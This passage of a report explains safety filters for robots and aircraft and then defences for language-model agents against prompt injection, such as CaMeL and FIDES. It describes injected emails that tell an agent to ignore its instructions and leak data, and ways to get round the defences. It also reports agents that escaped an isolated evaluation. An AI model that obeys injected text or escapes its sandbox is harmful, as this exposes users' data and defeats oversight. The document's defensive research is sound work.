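One of the five plants was a one-tenth-scale racing car. In a more realistic simulator, an ordinary path-following controller hit an obstacle in all five runs, and the backup controller alone hit one in four. With the filter, the car finished all five runs without a collision. It also avoided six obstacles on a real track. The backup's four collisions show that the simulator differed from the verified model, which, for example, keeps the width of the free corridor constant. The filtered car was also programmed to brake if it left the verified region, so the proof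 alone does not explain its lack of collisions.

A weaker guarantee limits how often the filter is wrong. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter for controllers that work from camera images. A network predicts how safe the next state will be, and the filter subtracts a margin from this prediction based on how much the network's past predictions overstated safety. The margin tends to grow after an error and shrinks after a run of good predictions.

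If the target error rate is α and r sets how fast the filter adapts, the average error rate over T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + r)/(rT)

where α₁ is the filter's initial setting. With α, α₁ and r all at 5%, the difference is at most 20/T. That allows up to 25 errors in the first 100 checks and about 1,820 in an hour at ten checks a second. An error means that the safety score came out lower than the filter had allowed for, which need not cause an accident. But the errors can all come in a row, and the score itself comes from a trained network. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and do not certify the backup. In simulation, their filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed margin.

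Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, kept the structure of a predictive filter but learned its parameters by trial and error instead of deriving them from a model. In one simulated test, a cart balancing a pole received commands with random errors averaging 8, against a motor limit of 10. Without a filter, the system broke its limits in 85% of time steps. An ordinary neural network trained as a filter reduced this to about 10%, and the new filter reduced it to zero. A conventional predictive filter failed because it could not find a permitted plan. The new filter also needed about a thirty-sixth of the conventional filter's computation.

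The filter is "model-free" only in a limited sense. It learned by interacting with a simulator, which is a model, and it broke limits during training. Yin and colleagues also give a test that can certify the finished filter for every incoming command, but the test needs the plant's equations and assumes they are linear. The simulated cart and pole were nonlinear, so the evidence that the filter works on them is the count of violations.

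### Training a policy with its filter

Engineers can add a filter to a trained policy, but the policy may then keep issuing commands that the filter rejects. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared adding the filter after training with training the policy with the filter in place from the start. Their four-legged robots played a game in which an attacker tried to reach a line and a defender tried to stop it. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The filter was a pair of neural networks, trained against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail.

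The table shows results from the simulated game, for the new method and three common ways of training for safety:

| Training method | Filter | Games won | Games without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | Training and play | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Attempt ends at a violation | None | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Attempt ends at a violation | Play only | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Adjustable penalty | None | 63.0% | 67.6% |
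| Adjustable penalty | Play only | 49.5% | 75.7% |
| Fixed penalty | None | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Fixed penalty | Play only | 41.6% | 76.6% |

Adding the filter only during play lowered the win rate of all three policies and did not always make them safer. In a symmetric version of the game, doing this raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates hardly changed.

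Wu and colleagues then tested a real robot against a person. The policy trained behind the filter avoided violations in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. They proved that a perfect filter does not worsen a player's performance against opponents who also play safely, but the learned filter is imperfect, and about one simulated game in eight included a violation even with the filter in place throughout.

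Cao, Zhao and colleagues explain how training behind a filter can also go wrong. When the filter replaces a command completely, many different proposals from the network lead to the same result, so the network gets little information about how to improve. In their tests with a cart and pole, the backup steered towards one position while the task rewarded another 10 or 20 centimetres away. The filter's interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and learning stalled.

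Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × network's command + λ × backup's command

The backup's weight λ is 0 deep inside the safe region and rises to 1 at the edge, where the backup takes over completely. Training also adjusts how sharply λ rises. AutoSafe had no violations in any of four simulated tasks, each with five training runs. On a simulated quadrotor drone, a switching filter averaged 50 violations and a score of 17.5, while AutoSafe's average score was 741. In a task that regulated blood glucose, neither had any violations and the switching filter scored slightly higher. AutoSafe was also trained on a real cart and pole. Its guarantee still comes from the complete handover at the edge, so it is only as reliable as the model the backup uses.

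### Safe but stuck

A filter can keep a robot safe but prevent it from ever finishing its task. Suppose a round obstacle lies directly between a robot and its target. The controller steers the robot straight at the target, and at the obstacle's edge the filter removes the part of the command that leads into the obstacle. If the obstacle's centre is exactly on the line between the robot and the target, the filter removes the whole command and the robot stops.

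Whether this matters depends on how the robot moves when it is slightly off the line. Suppose an obstacle has a radius of 1 metre and its centre is 3 metres from the target. If the controller pulls equally hard in every direction, a robot slightly off the line slides round the obstacle. If it pulls back towards the line more than four times as hard as it pulls forwards, the robot returns to the sticking point and stays there. Without the obstacle, either controller would bring the robot to the target.

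Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, studied such resting points. When a linear controller has to steer around a single obstacle, a barrier-function filter always creates at least one. A designer can at best make it unstable, so that the slightest nudge frees the robot. Chen and colleagues did this by adjusting the controller and filter together. In a simulated scene with five obstacles, the original design had three stable resting points where robots got trapped. After training, the remaining resting points were all unstable, and every simulated robot reached its target. The robots were simulated as points in a plane, and the controller set their velocity directly, so the result may not carry over to real machines.

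### Filters in aircraft

Fighter jets in everyday service have carried a safety filter for more than a decade. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the jet's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls the jet up if it is about to hit the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. A common cause is a pilot passing out in a hard turn. Edwards Air Force Base describes a trainee who lost consciousness this way and survived because the system pulled the jet up.

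The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the F-16 system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. The saves are good evidence that a filter can take over from an incapacitated pilot, but weaker evidence that it can restrain a hostile or strangely trained controller, because human pilots are trying not to crash. Pilots can also override the system, as Defence Blog notes, so it does not guard against every possible command.

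Learned controllers have flown the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the controllers taught themselves air combat instead of learning from pilots' reports. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Engineers sometimes loaded new software while the jet was in the air.

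Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the jet's automatic "safety trips" protected it very well from "completely unproven robots". He said every test was low-risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. Safety pilots were also on board to take control, but DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. DARPA (2023) found some differences between the simulator and real flight but no major problems.

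The flights showed that a team can change and test unproven controllers in a real jet without an accident. They are much weaker evidence of how reliable the automatic protection is. The published accounts don't include how often the safety trips took over or how many of those interventions prevented damage. Safety pilots were also on board, so the filter was never the only protection. The Air Force has not released the results of the dogfights.

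In September 2024 the same jet carried a newer filter, based on barrier functions, that blended a human pilot's commands with a backup controller's. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 tests, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break its limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter that steered an X-62A flown by a neural-network controller away from another aircraft, but only in simulation.

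ASTM International standardised this architecture, under the name run-time assurance, in F3269, which it first published in 2017 for drones and later extended to other aircraft. Under the standard, a developer may use a complex function that would be hard to certify, provided that a trusted monitor can hand control to a trusted recovery function. Developers can use the standard to identify which parts need the most rigorous engineering, but it does not define the safe region for a particular aircraft, and following it does not show how often a filter fails.

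### How filters fail

The wet road is an example of a wrong model. A designer can assume the weakest plausible brakes, but the vehicle will then stop 2.7 metres earlier on dry roads too. An error in the model matters more with a learned controller, because one rewarded for speed may drive right up to the filter's limit at every obstacle, while a cautious driver would rarely reach it.

A filter with a poor model can be worse than no filter. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, a cart had to follow a moving target, with errors averaging 5 in its commands. The cart broke its limits in 23% of time steps without a filter and in 68% with the conventional predictive filter, which used a linear approximation of the cart and pole. Yin and colleagues also blame the filter's short planning horizon, which can let the system reach states from which no plan works.

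Late data has a similar effect. If the readings are 0.3 seconds old, the car may have been accelerating for 0.4 seconds by the time the filter can act on its next check. It would then be travelling at 11.2 metres per second and would need a gap of 16.8 metres instead of 11.6. Clement and colleagues' filter dealt with a steering delay of 0.11 seconds by predicting where the car would be when the command took effect. False data is harder to handle. An extra 2 metres of margin is enough if a sensor overstates the gap by up to 2 metres, but no margin makes up for a sensor that doesn't detect the obstacle.

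Sometimes no available command is safe. If a pedestrian steps out 6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, full braking still leads to a collision at 6.3 metres per second. The proof doesn't apply, because the plant is outside C from that moment. The filter still needs a rule for this case, because the actuators have to receive some command.

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) use a fixed set of rules to filter what a robot's learned parts propose, and no learned part can overrule the filter. They stress that the filter determines which rules the robot obeys but does not certify that the robot is physically safe, since an unexpected load or a blind spot can make the rules wrong. The learned parts could not replace the rules, because their collision predictor missed 14% of collisions in simulation. The robots also have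 four options to try in order: stop, back up along the path they came by, search for a new plan, and ask a person to take over. Stopping works for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but not for an aircraft in flight or a humanoid robot in mid-step.

A filter may intervene so often that the learned controller contributes little. A filter controlled Clement and colleagues' simulated racing car 58% of the time. Zhong and colleagues recommend reporting both a robot's collision rate and how often it falls back on each of its four options, because a robot that constantly stops is safe but useless. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to switch a filter off. According to Air Combat Command, Auto GCAS is therefore required to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

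## Limits on what software agents can do

A safety filter can calculate a car's stopping distance because braking follows known physics, but no such law predicts the harm an email will do. A language-model agent writes text, and ordinary software carries out parts of that text as tool calls, such as sending a message or running a program. The model is the controller, the tools are its actuators, and the accounts, files and machines that the tools can change are the plant.

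Could such a plant have a limit that holds whatever text the model writes? The argument for the 380°F oven had four premises, and each has a counterpart in software:

1. Harm passes through a known channel. The oven gets its heat only from the heater.
2. The amount passing through the channel is bounded. The heater has a maximum power.
3. Harm grows no faster than that amount. The oven's final rise in temperature is proportional to the heater's power.
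4. The agent cannot alter the channel. The oven's controller cannot fit a stronger heater or add a blanket.

If A is the amount that passes, B is its maximum and c is the most harm one unit can do, then for every sequence of commands

harm ≤ cA ≤ cB

An unlisted channel adds harm that A does not include, and an agent that can alter the channel can raise B or c. The proportionality follows from physics for the oven, but in software somebody has to choose a kind of harm for which it holds.

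### A payment card, an inbox and a computer

If a shopping agent has a prepaid card that holds $200, and harm means money taken from the card, the owner can lose at most $200. This limit holds whether the model is confused, hijacked or malicious.

The details of the cap matter, though. A card that allows $50 per purchase with no total can lose $5,000 in 100 purchases. Boeing made the same mistake when it limited each activation of MCAS but not the total. A $200 cap that resets every month allows $2,400 a year, and it doesn't restrict what the agent buys. The agent might also sign a contract that puts its owner in debt without any money passing through the card. If the agent can read the inbox where the bank sends confirmation codes, it may be able to raise the cap itself, which breaks the independence condition.

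An email agent is harder to limit. Suppose its mail server accepts at most 20 messages a day of up to 1,000 characters each. The agent can then send no more than 20,000 characters a day, but the harm it can do is not proportional to how much it sends. It could leak a password in a dozen characters, and one short message asking the accounts department to approve a payment could do more harm than a year of spam.

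Safety limits can still prevent some narrower kinds of harm. If the email server delivers only to five approved addresses and the agent cannot edit the list, the agent cannot email private data directly to anyone else. One of the five recipients could still forward the data, and the agent could give all five terrible advice.

Almost none of the premises behind these limits hold for an agent that writes and runs code. It can affect the world through the network, shared files, and the people who later run its code. Caps on memory and running time limit how much computing it does, but deleting a folder takes very little computing. Its programs also run on the machine that enforces the caps, so a flaw in the enforcement may let a program remove them.

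Listing the channels is an old problem. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) goes back to a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who asked how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. Guaranteeing this requires finding and removing every possible channel, including covert ones that nobody meant for communication. Lampson suspected this might be impossible even in moderately complicated systems, and suggested limiting how much data can pass through the channels that cannot be removed.

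Limiting how fast a channel can carry data prevents some harms but not others. A link that can physically carry only 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years to copy a one-terabyte file, such as the weights of a large model, but only a tenth of a second to send a 100-bit password.

### Instructions hidden in data

Agents need such limits even when the model has no harmful goals, because anyone who can add text to the model's input may be able to direct it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

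*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers fixed that by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so nobody has found an equivalent fix inside the model.

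Training models to resist injections helps, but attackers can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. They also cite a study of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

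### How CaMeL handles a malicious email

The alternative is to accept that the model may be fooled and limit what it can then do. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a well-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's suggestion to use two language models. A planner can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

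An example from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, shows what this is for. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. CaMeL would deal with the request as follows:

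1. The planner sees the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program: fetch the emails about Project X, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it fetches the emails, it tags each one with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the malicious email. Even if it obeys, all it can do is return text, which the interpreter stores as the summary. The summary inherits the tags of the emails.
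4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the call against a policy, a few lines of code that look at the tool, its inputs and their tags.

The attacker's message never goes out, because the program has no step that sends it. But the attacker can still change the summary, perhaps to say that the project has been cancelled.

The tags matter more when the plan depends on untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the notes to Bob at the address in his last email. The attacker cannot add a step but may get the quarantined model to return a different address. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks tags because separating the two models does not protect the data passed to a correctly chosen tool. Here the tag shows that the address came from an email, so a policy can block its use.

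A strict policy can also block honest requests. If the manager did not receive the original emails, the tags do not list the manager as a permitted reader, so the policy would block the summary the user asked for. CaMeL can then ask the user to approve the action. Narisetty and colleagues object that an attacker could deceive the user into approving it, and that people who see many approval requests get tired of checking them.

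### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with hidden attacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as much text as the unprotected agent. *ToolFence* (2026) later found that CaMeL was much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

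A loss of seven percentage points is small, but it may depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of the 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. Each also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. A planner that has not allowed for a login step cannot add one later. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on these tasks, and *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of them.

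The same problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write out every branch in advance, including what to do if a cookie notice appears or a click fails. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo. Protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

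An attacker could not add a new action to these plans but could still choose among the existing ones. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it as part of its normal routine, which took it to the attacker's website. Policies are little help here because a click at a certain point on the screen might close a window or delete a file, whereas "send email" always means the same thing.

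### Labels for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, uses a more flexible version of the same idea. Its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. To do this safely, the system labels every piece of data with how far to trust it and who may read it.

The labels combine by simple rules. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a text based on both. In general,

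readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

and the result is trusted only if every source is. Two policies use these labels. A tool call with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to make it came from trusted data, and information may go only to people on its list of readers.

An ordinary agent would soon be unable to do anything under these policies, because reading a single untrusted email makes all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planner. The planner instead receives a name, such as "email 3, body", which it can pass to a tool without reading the text.

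The table shows results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It includes only the attacks that Costa and colleagues judged to have really succeeded. The percentages are the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no policies | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary planner with policies | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
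| FIDES without policies | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policies stopped the attacks with either planner, and hiding the untrusted text recovered some of the lost tasks outside travel. A stronger model, o1, raised the protected system's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Some of the remaining losses are by design, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want it to do.

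Sometimes the planner needs to know something about the untrusted text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, so that at most one bit of information from the text reaches the planner. That limit holds, but the possible harm depends on the question. If the question is whether an invoice looks genuine, a single "yes" could release a $10,000 payment.

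Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that the agent never copies secret data into a place where the wrong person can read it. This property does not cover what someone can infer from the agent's choices. For example, a program could read a 16-digit card number and send one message per digit, using a different harmless phrase for each value. The messages would reveal the number without copying any digit. Blocking such leaks too would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent reads a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

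### Six patterns

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six designs that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six require that untrusted text be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects once an agent has taken it in, but they differ in how much they let the agent do.

| Pattern | What hostile text cannot do | What it can still do |
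|---|---|---|
| The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Reach the model through those results | Lead to a wrong choice from the list, if it is in the request itself |
| The model fixes a list of actions before reading anything | Add an action | Change the contents of an email on the list |
| A separate model handles each document and gives a restricted answer | Affect how the agent treats other documents | Get its own document misjudged |
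| A planner directs a quarantined model | Call a tool | Corrupt the text that the quarantined model returns |
| The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Add a step to the program | Change the data that the program handles |
| The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Shape the wording of the answer | Influence the search that came before it |

The last column is long because none of these designs checks whether an answer is true or an approved action is wise. If five reviews of a toaster are fake, an agent can follow its plan correctly and still recommend a bad toaster.

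Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for particular jobs. In their safest design for a coding agent, for example, the agent never sees other people's code or documentation. A quarantined model converts these into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of no more than, say, 30 characters. An attacker would struggle to fit an instruction into that list, but the coding agent loses the explanations and examples that a programmer would want to read.

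### Which controllers these designs cover

The safety filters CaMeL and FIDES protect better against a fooled model than against a hostile one. Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES, assume that the language models are trustworthy and that the attacker controls only the data. CaMeL's fixed plan likewise protects the user only if the planner wrote a good plan, since a hostile planner could put a harmful step in the program from the start.

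The policy checks cover more, because the interpreter applies them to every call, whoever wrote the program, but their protection depends on how the policy is worded. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, treats any value that the planner writes into the program as trusted. A hostile planner could therefore write in an attacker's address and satisfy a rule that recipients must come from a trusted source. A rule that mail may go only to five listed addresses would still block that address.

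The trusted base is also large. It includes the interpreter, the policies, and whatever attaches the first labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that if a user pastes in text from a malicious website, the system treats it as the user's own request. In one deployed form of FIDES, data that a programmer forgets to label counts as trusted.

The interpreter has known gaps too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) relays a finding that CaMeL sometimes leaves a value marked as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition, particularly through a branch the program did not take. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that CaMeL's designers argued from its design that it is secure but did not prove it.

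### Two protected agents can make an unprotected pair

Joining two passive machines gives a passive machine, so robot designers can check each one separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that combining agents protected by CaMeL does not guarantee a protected system. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the lead agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The lead agent had a second agent fetch the applications from a database and a third send the message.

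One database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted data, but the one in charge then included the summary, with the instruction still in it, in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated that request as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added the email to its plan. The data leaked even though every agent kept to its own plan.

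The repair sends instructions and data separately and keeps the tags attached when data moves between agents. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the repair, averaged over five models. All 949 attacks on one of the five, GPT-5.5, failed even without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the model is immune, since other researchers had found attacks that worked on every leading model they tested.

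Protection may also interfere less with agents' work as models improve. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The repair lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two.

CaMeLoT improves on CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. Suppose a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the machine, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of every order in which its steps could happen and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planner gets a description of the problem and tries again. The diagram allows loops to repeat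 any number of times. Like a shape drawn around a reachable set, this catches every violation that a loop could cause but sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from attacks that researchers wrote before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues tried a tailored attack on another system, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the tailored attack succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. But they used only one kind of attack on a small model. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

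### A barrier, not a feedback

The fuel in a TRIGA reactor opposes a power surge more strongly as it heats up. A computer has no comparable effect that grows stronger as a program gets closer to escaping its sandbox, or isolated environment. A sandbox is a barrier people build from access rules, and it holds only if the rules and the software and hardware they depend on have no flaw that the program can use.

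The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated evaluation in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as one sign of growing risk.

Removing hardware gives a firmer limit. A computer with no network connection cannot send an email, just as a chemical plant with no cyclohexane cannot leak it. But people still read the computer's output and may act on it, so text can still cause harm. Bounding that harm would require predicting the text's effects on readers and everything they influence, which is a task for the more ambitious proposals to prove AI systems safe.

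When a barrier fails, the remaining protection is usually active. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes for research models and further layers of safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that one of these safeguards can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

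A halt system needs power, a working signal and someone or something to give the order, whereas a TRIGA pulse is over in about a fiftieth of a second without any of them. The 35 seconds also begin only with the order. If an agent takes r actions a second and the problem goes unnoticed for D seconds, it can take up to

r(D + 35)

actions before it stops. At ten actions a second and five minutes to notice, that is 3,350. Limiting the agent to one action every ten seconds would reduce it to about 33, but one of those could still be the one that matters.

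### Too weak to do harm

In AI safety, the closest thing to a limit that holds whatever the controller does is the argument that a model is not capable enough to cause a disaster. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, discuss how a developer could justify training or releasing a model with a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A safety case can claim that the system cannot cause one, that control measures would prevent it, that the system is trustworthy though capable of harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

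The arguments from inability and from control can both hold even if the model tries to cause harm. Control measures restrain a capable model from outside, as a safety filter does. The argument from inability needs no such restraint, so it is more like the argument about the weak heater. But it relies on the controller's lack of skill rather than on a weak plant, and developers keep improving the controller. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability, and that later ones will need a different argument once models cross dangerous capability thresholds.

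An agent's ability to complete a dangerous task could increase abruptly. Suppose the task has five independent steps and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 3,000 attempts. A successor that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it about once in three. A fourfold improvement at each step makes success about a thousand times more likely.

Developers also infer inability from tests, which can miss what a model could do with better tools or more attempts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

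The $200 card has less of this weakness, because a cleverer model still cannot spend money that is not on the card, though it may find a way to borrow or persuade the owner to add more. For the agent that runs code, whether people know all its channels depends partly on what the agent can discover, so people need to recheck that too with every new model.

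## Proposals for provable limits on general AI systems

If a limit depends on a model's lack of skill, developers have to recheck it whenever the model improves. Some researchers hope to use mathematical proof to set limits that would hold however capable AI becomes. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call this the only path to controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, because even such a system "can't do what's provably impossible".

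Tegmark and Omohundro's plan builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in 1998. Each program comes with a proof that it will obey certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. A complete checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce the check. AI chips would run only programs with valid proofs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would carry out only actions proven to follow the rules. These checks would block terrorists at every stage of using AI to design and spread a virus.

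*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals and gave it a common structure. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A world model describes what the AI's actions could lead to. A verifier uses the model to check each action against the specification, and the AI can carry out only the actions that pass.

### Scheduling a town's electricity

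Suppose an AI system schedules a town's power supply. A transmission line that can safely carry 100 megawatts brings in power from outside, and two gas generators in the town can each supply up to 40 megawatts. Every hour the AI sets the generators' output, and the line supplies the rest of the town's demand.

- The safety specification is that the line never carries more than 100 megawatts.
- The world model is that the line carries the town's demand minus the generators' output, that demand stays between 110 and 130 megawatts, and that at most one generator fails.
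- The verifier calculates the worst case that the model allows.

If the AI proposes 25 megawatts from each generator, the line normally carries at most 130 − 50 = 80 megawatts. But if one generator fails, the line may have to carry 105, so the verifier rejects the plan. It accepts 30 megawatts from each, because the worst case is then exactly 100. Like the other safety filters, the verifier works with any controller whose plans it checks, even a malicious one.

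In general, let W be the set of situations that the model allows. The verifier approves an action a only if

for every w in W, the outcome of a in w meets the specification

A controller-independent limit has to hold for every command, whereas this check covers one command at a time. It covers that command in every situation the model allows, but it protects the town only if the real situation is one of them. If both generators get their gas from the same pipe and the pipe breaks, the line might have to carry 130 megawatts, even though the proof was correct.

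Extending this from a town's electricity to AI systems in general requires four things:

1. People can say precisely which outcomes count as harm.
2. A world model can cover everything that the AI's actions might lead to.
3. People or AI systems can find the proofs.
4. The machine in use matches the one in the proof, and the AI has no way around it.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees cannot be achieved for the most serious threats, at least in the near term. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered the main objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

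### Saying what counts as harm

Misinformation is harder to define than an overloaded power line. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Even a clearly defined harm may have too many causes to list. In a LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay, one programmer asked how anyone could prove that a program's innocent-looking requests would never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. The proof would need a description of every system the program might contact.

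A specification that is nearly right can also fail. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure may track harm well until an AI system starts optimising against it. For example, a specification might limit the line's *average* load over an hour to 100 megawatts. With demand at 130, the AI could save fuel and still average exactly 100 by switching both generators off for 20 minutes, which puts 130 megawatts on the line, and then keeping the line at 85 for the other 40.

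Defenders usually reply by proposing to specify less. Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, and would have designers define acceptable states for one system at a time. In a comment on her essay, Omohundro gives a similar answer about DNA. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and synthesis machines would make only those.

A machine can easily check a list, but a list is a narrower proposal than the ones Omohundro helped to write. The 2023 paper describes design software that produces only what is provably safe for humans, and the 2024 paper describes an AI system that can bound the risk of any sequence. With a list, the board has to judge the risk itself. A laboratory might also join two permitted fragments into a dangerous sequence. The limit would then have the same flaw as the one on MCAS, which restricted each activation but not the total.

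### Covering everything that could happen

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but, as Dickson notes, they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Eliminating all the software risk would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

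Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would mean simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that a model has to be correct but need not be precise. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. She suggests showing that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. If the virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein, that would take 90,000 small simulations instead of a single simulation too large to run.

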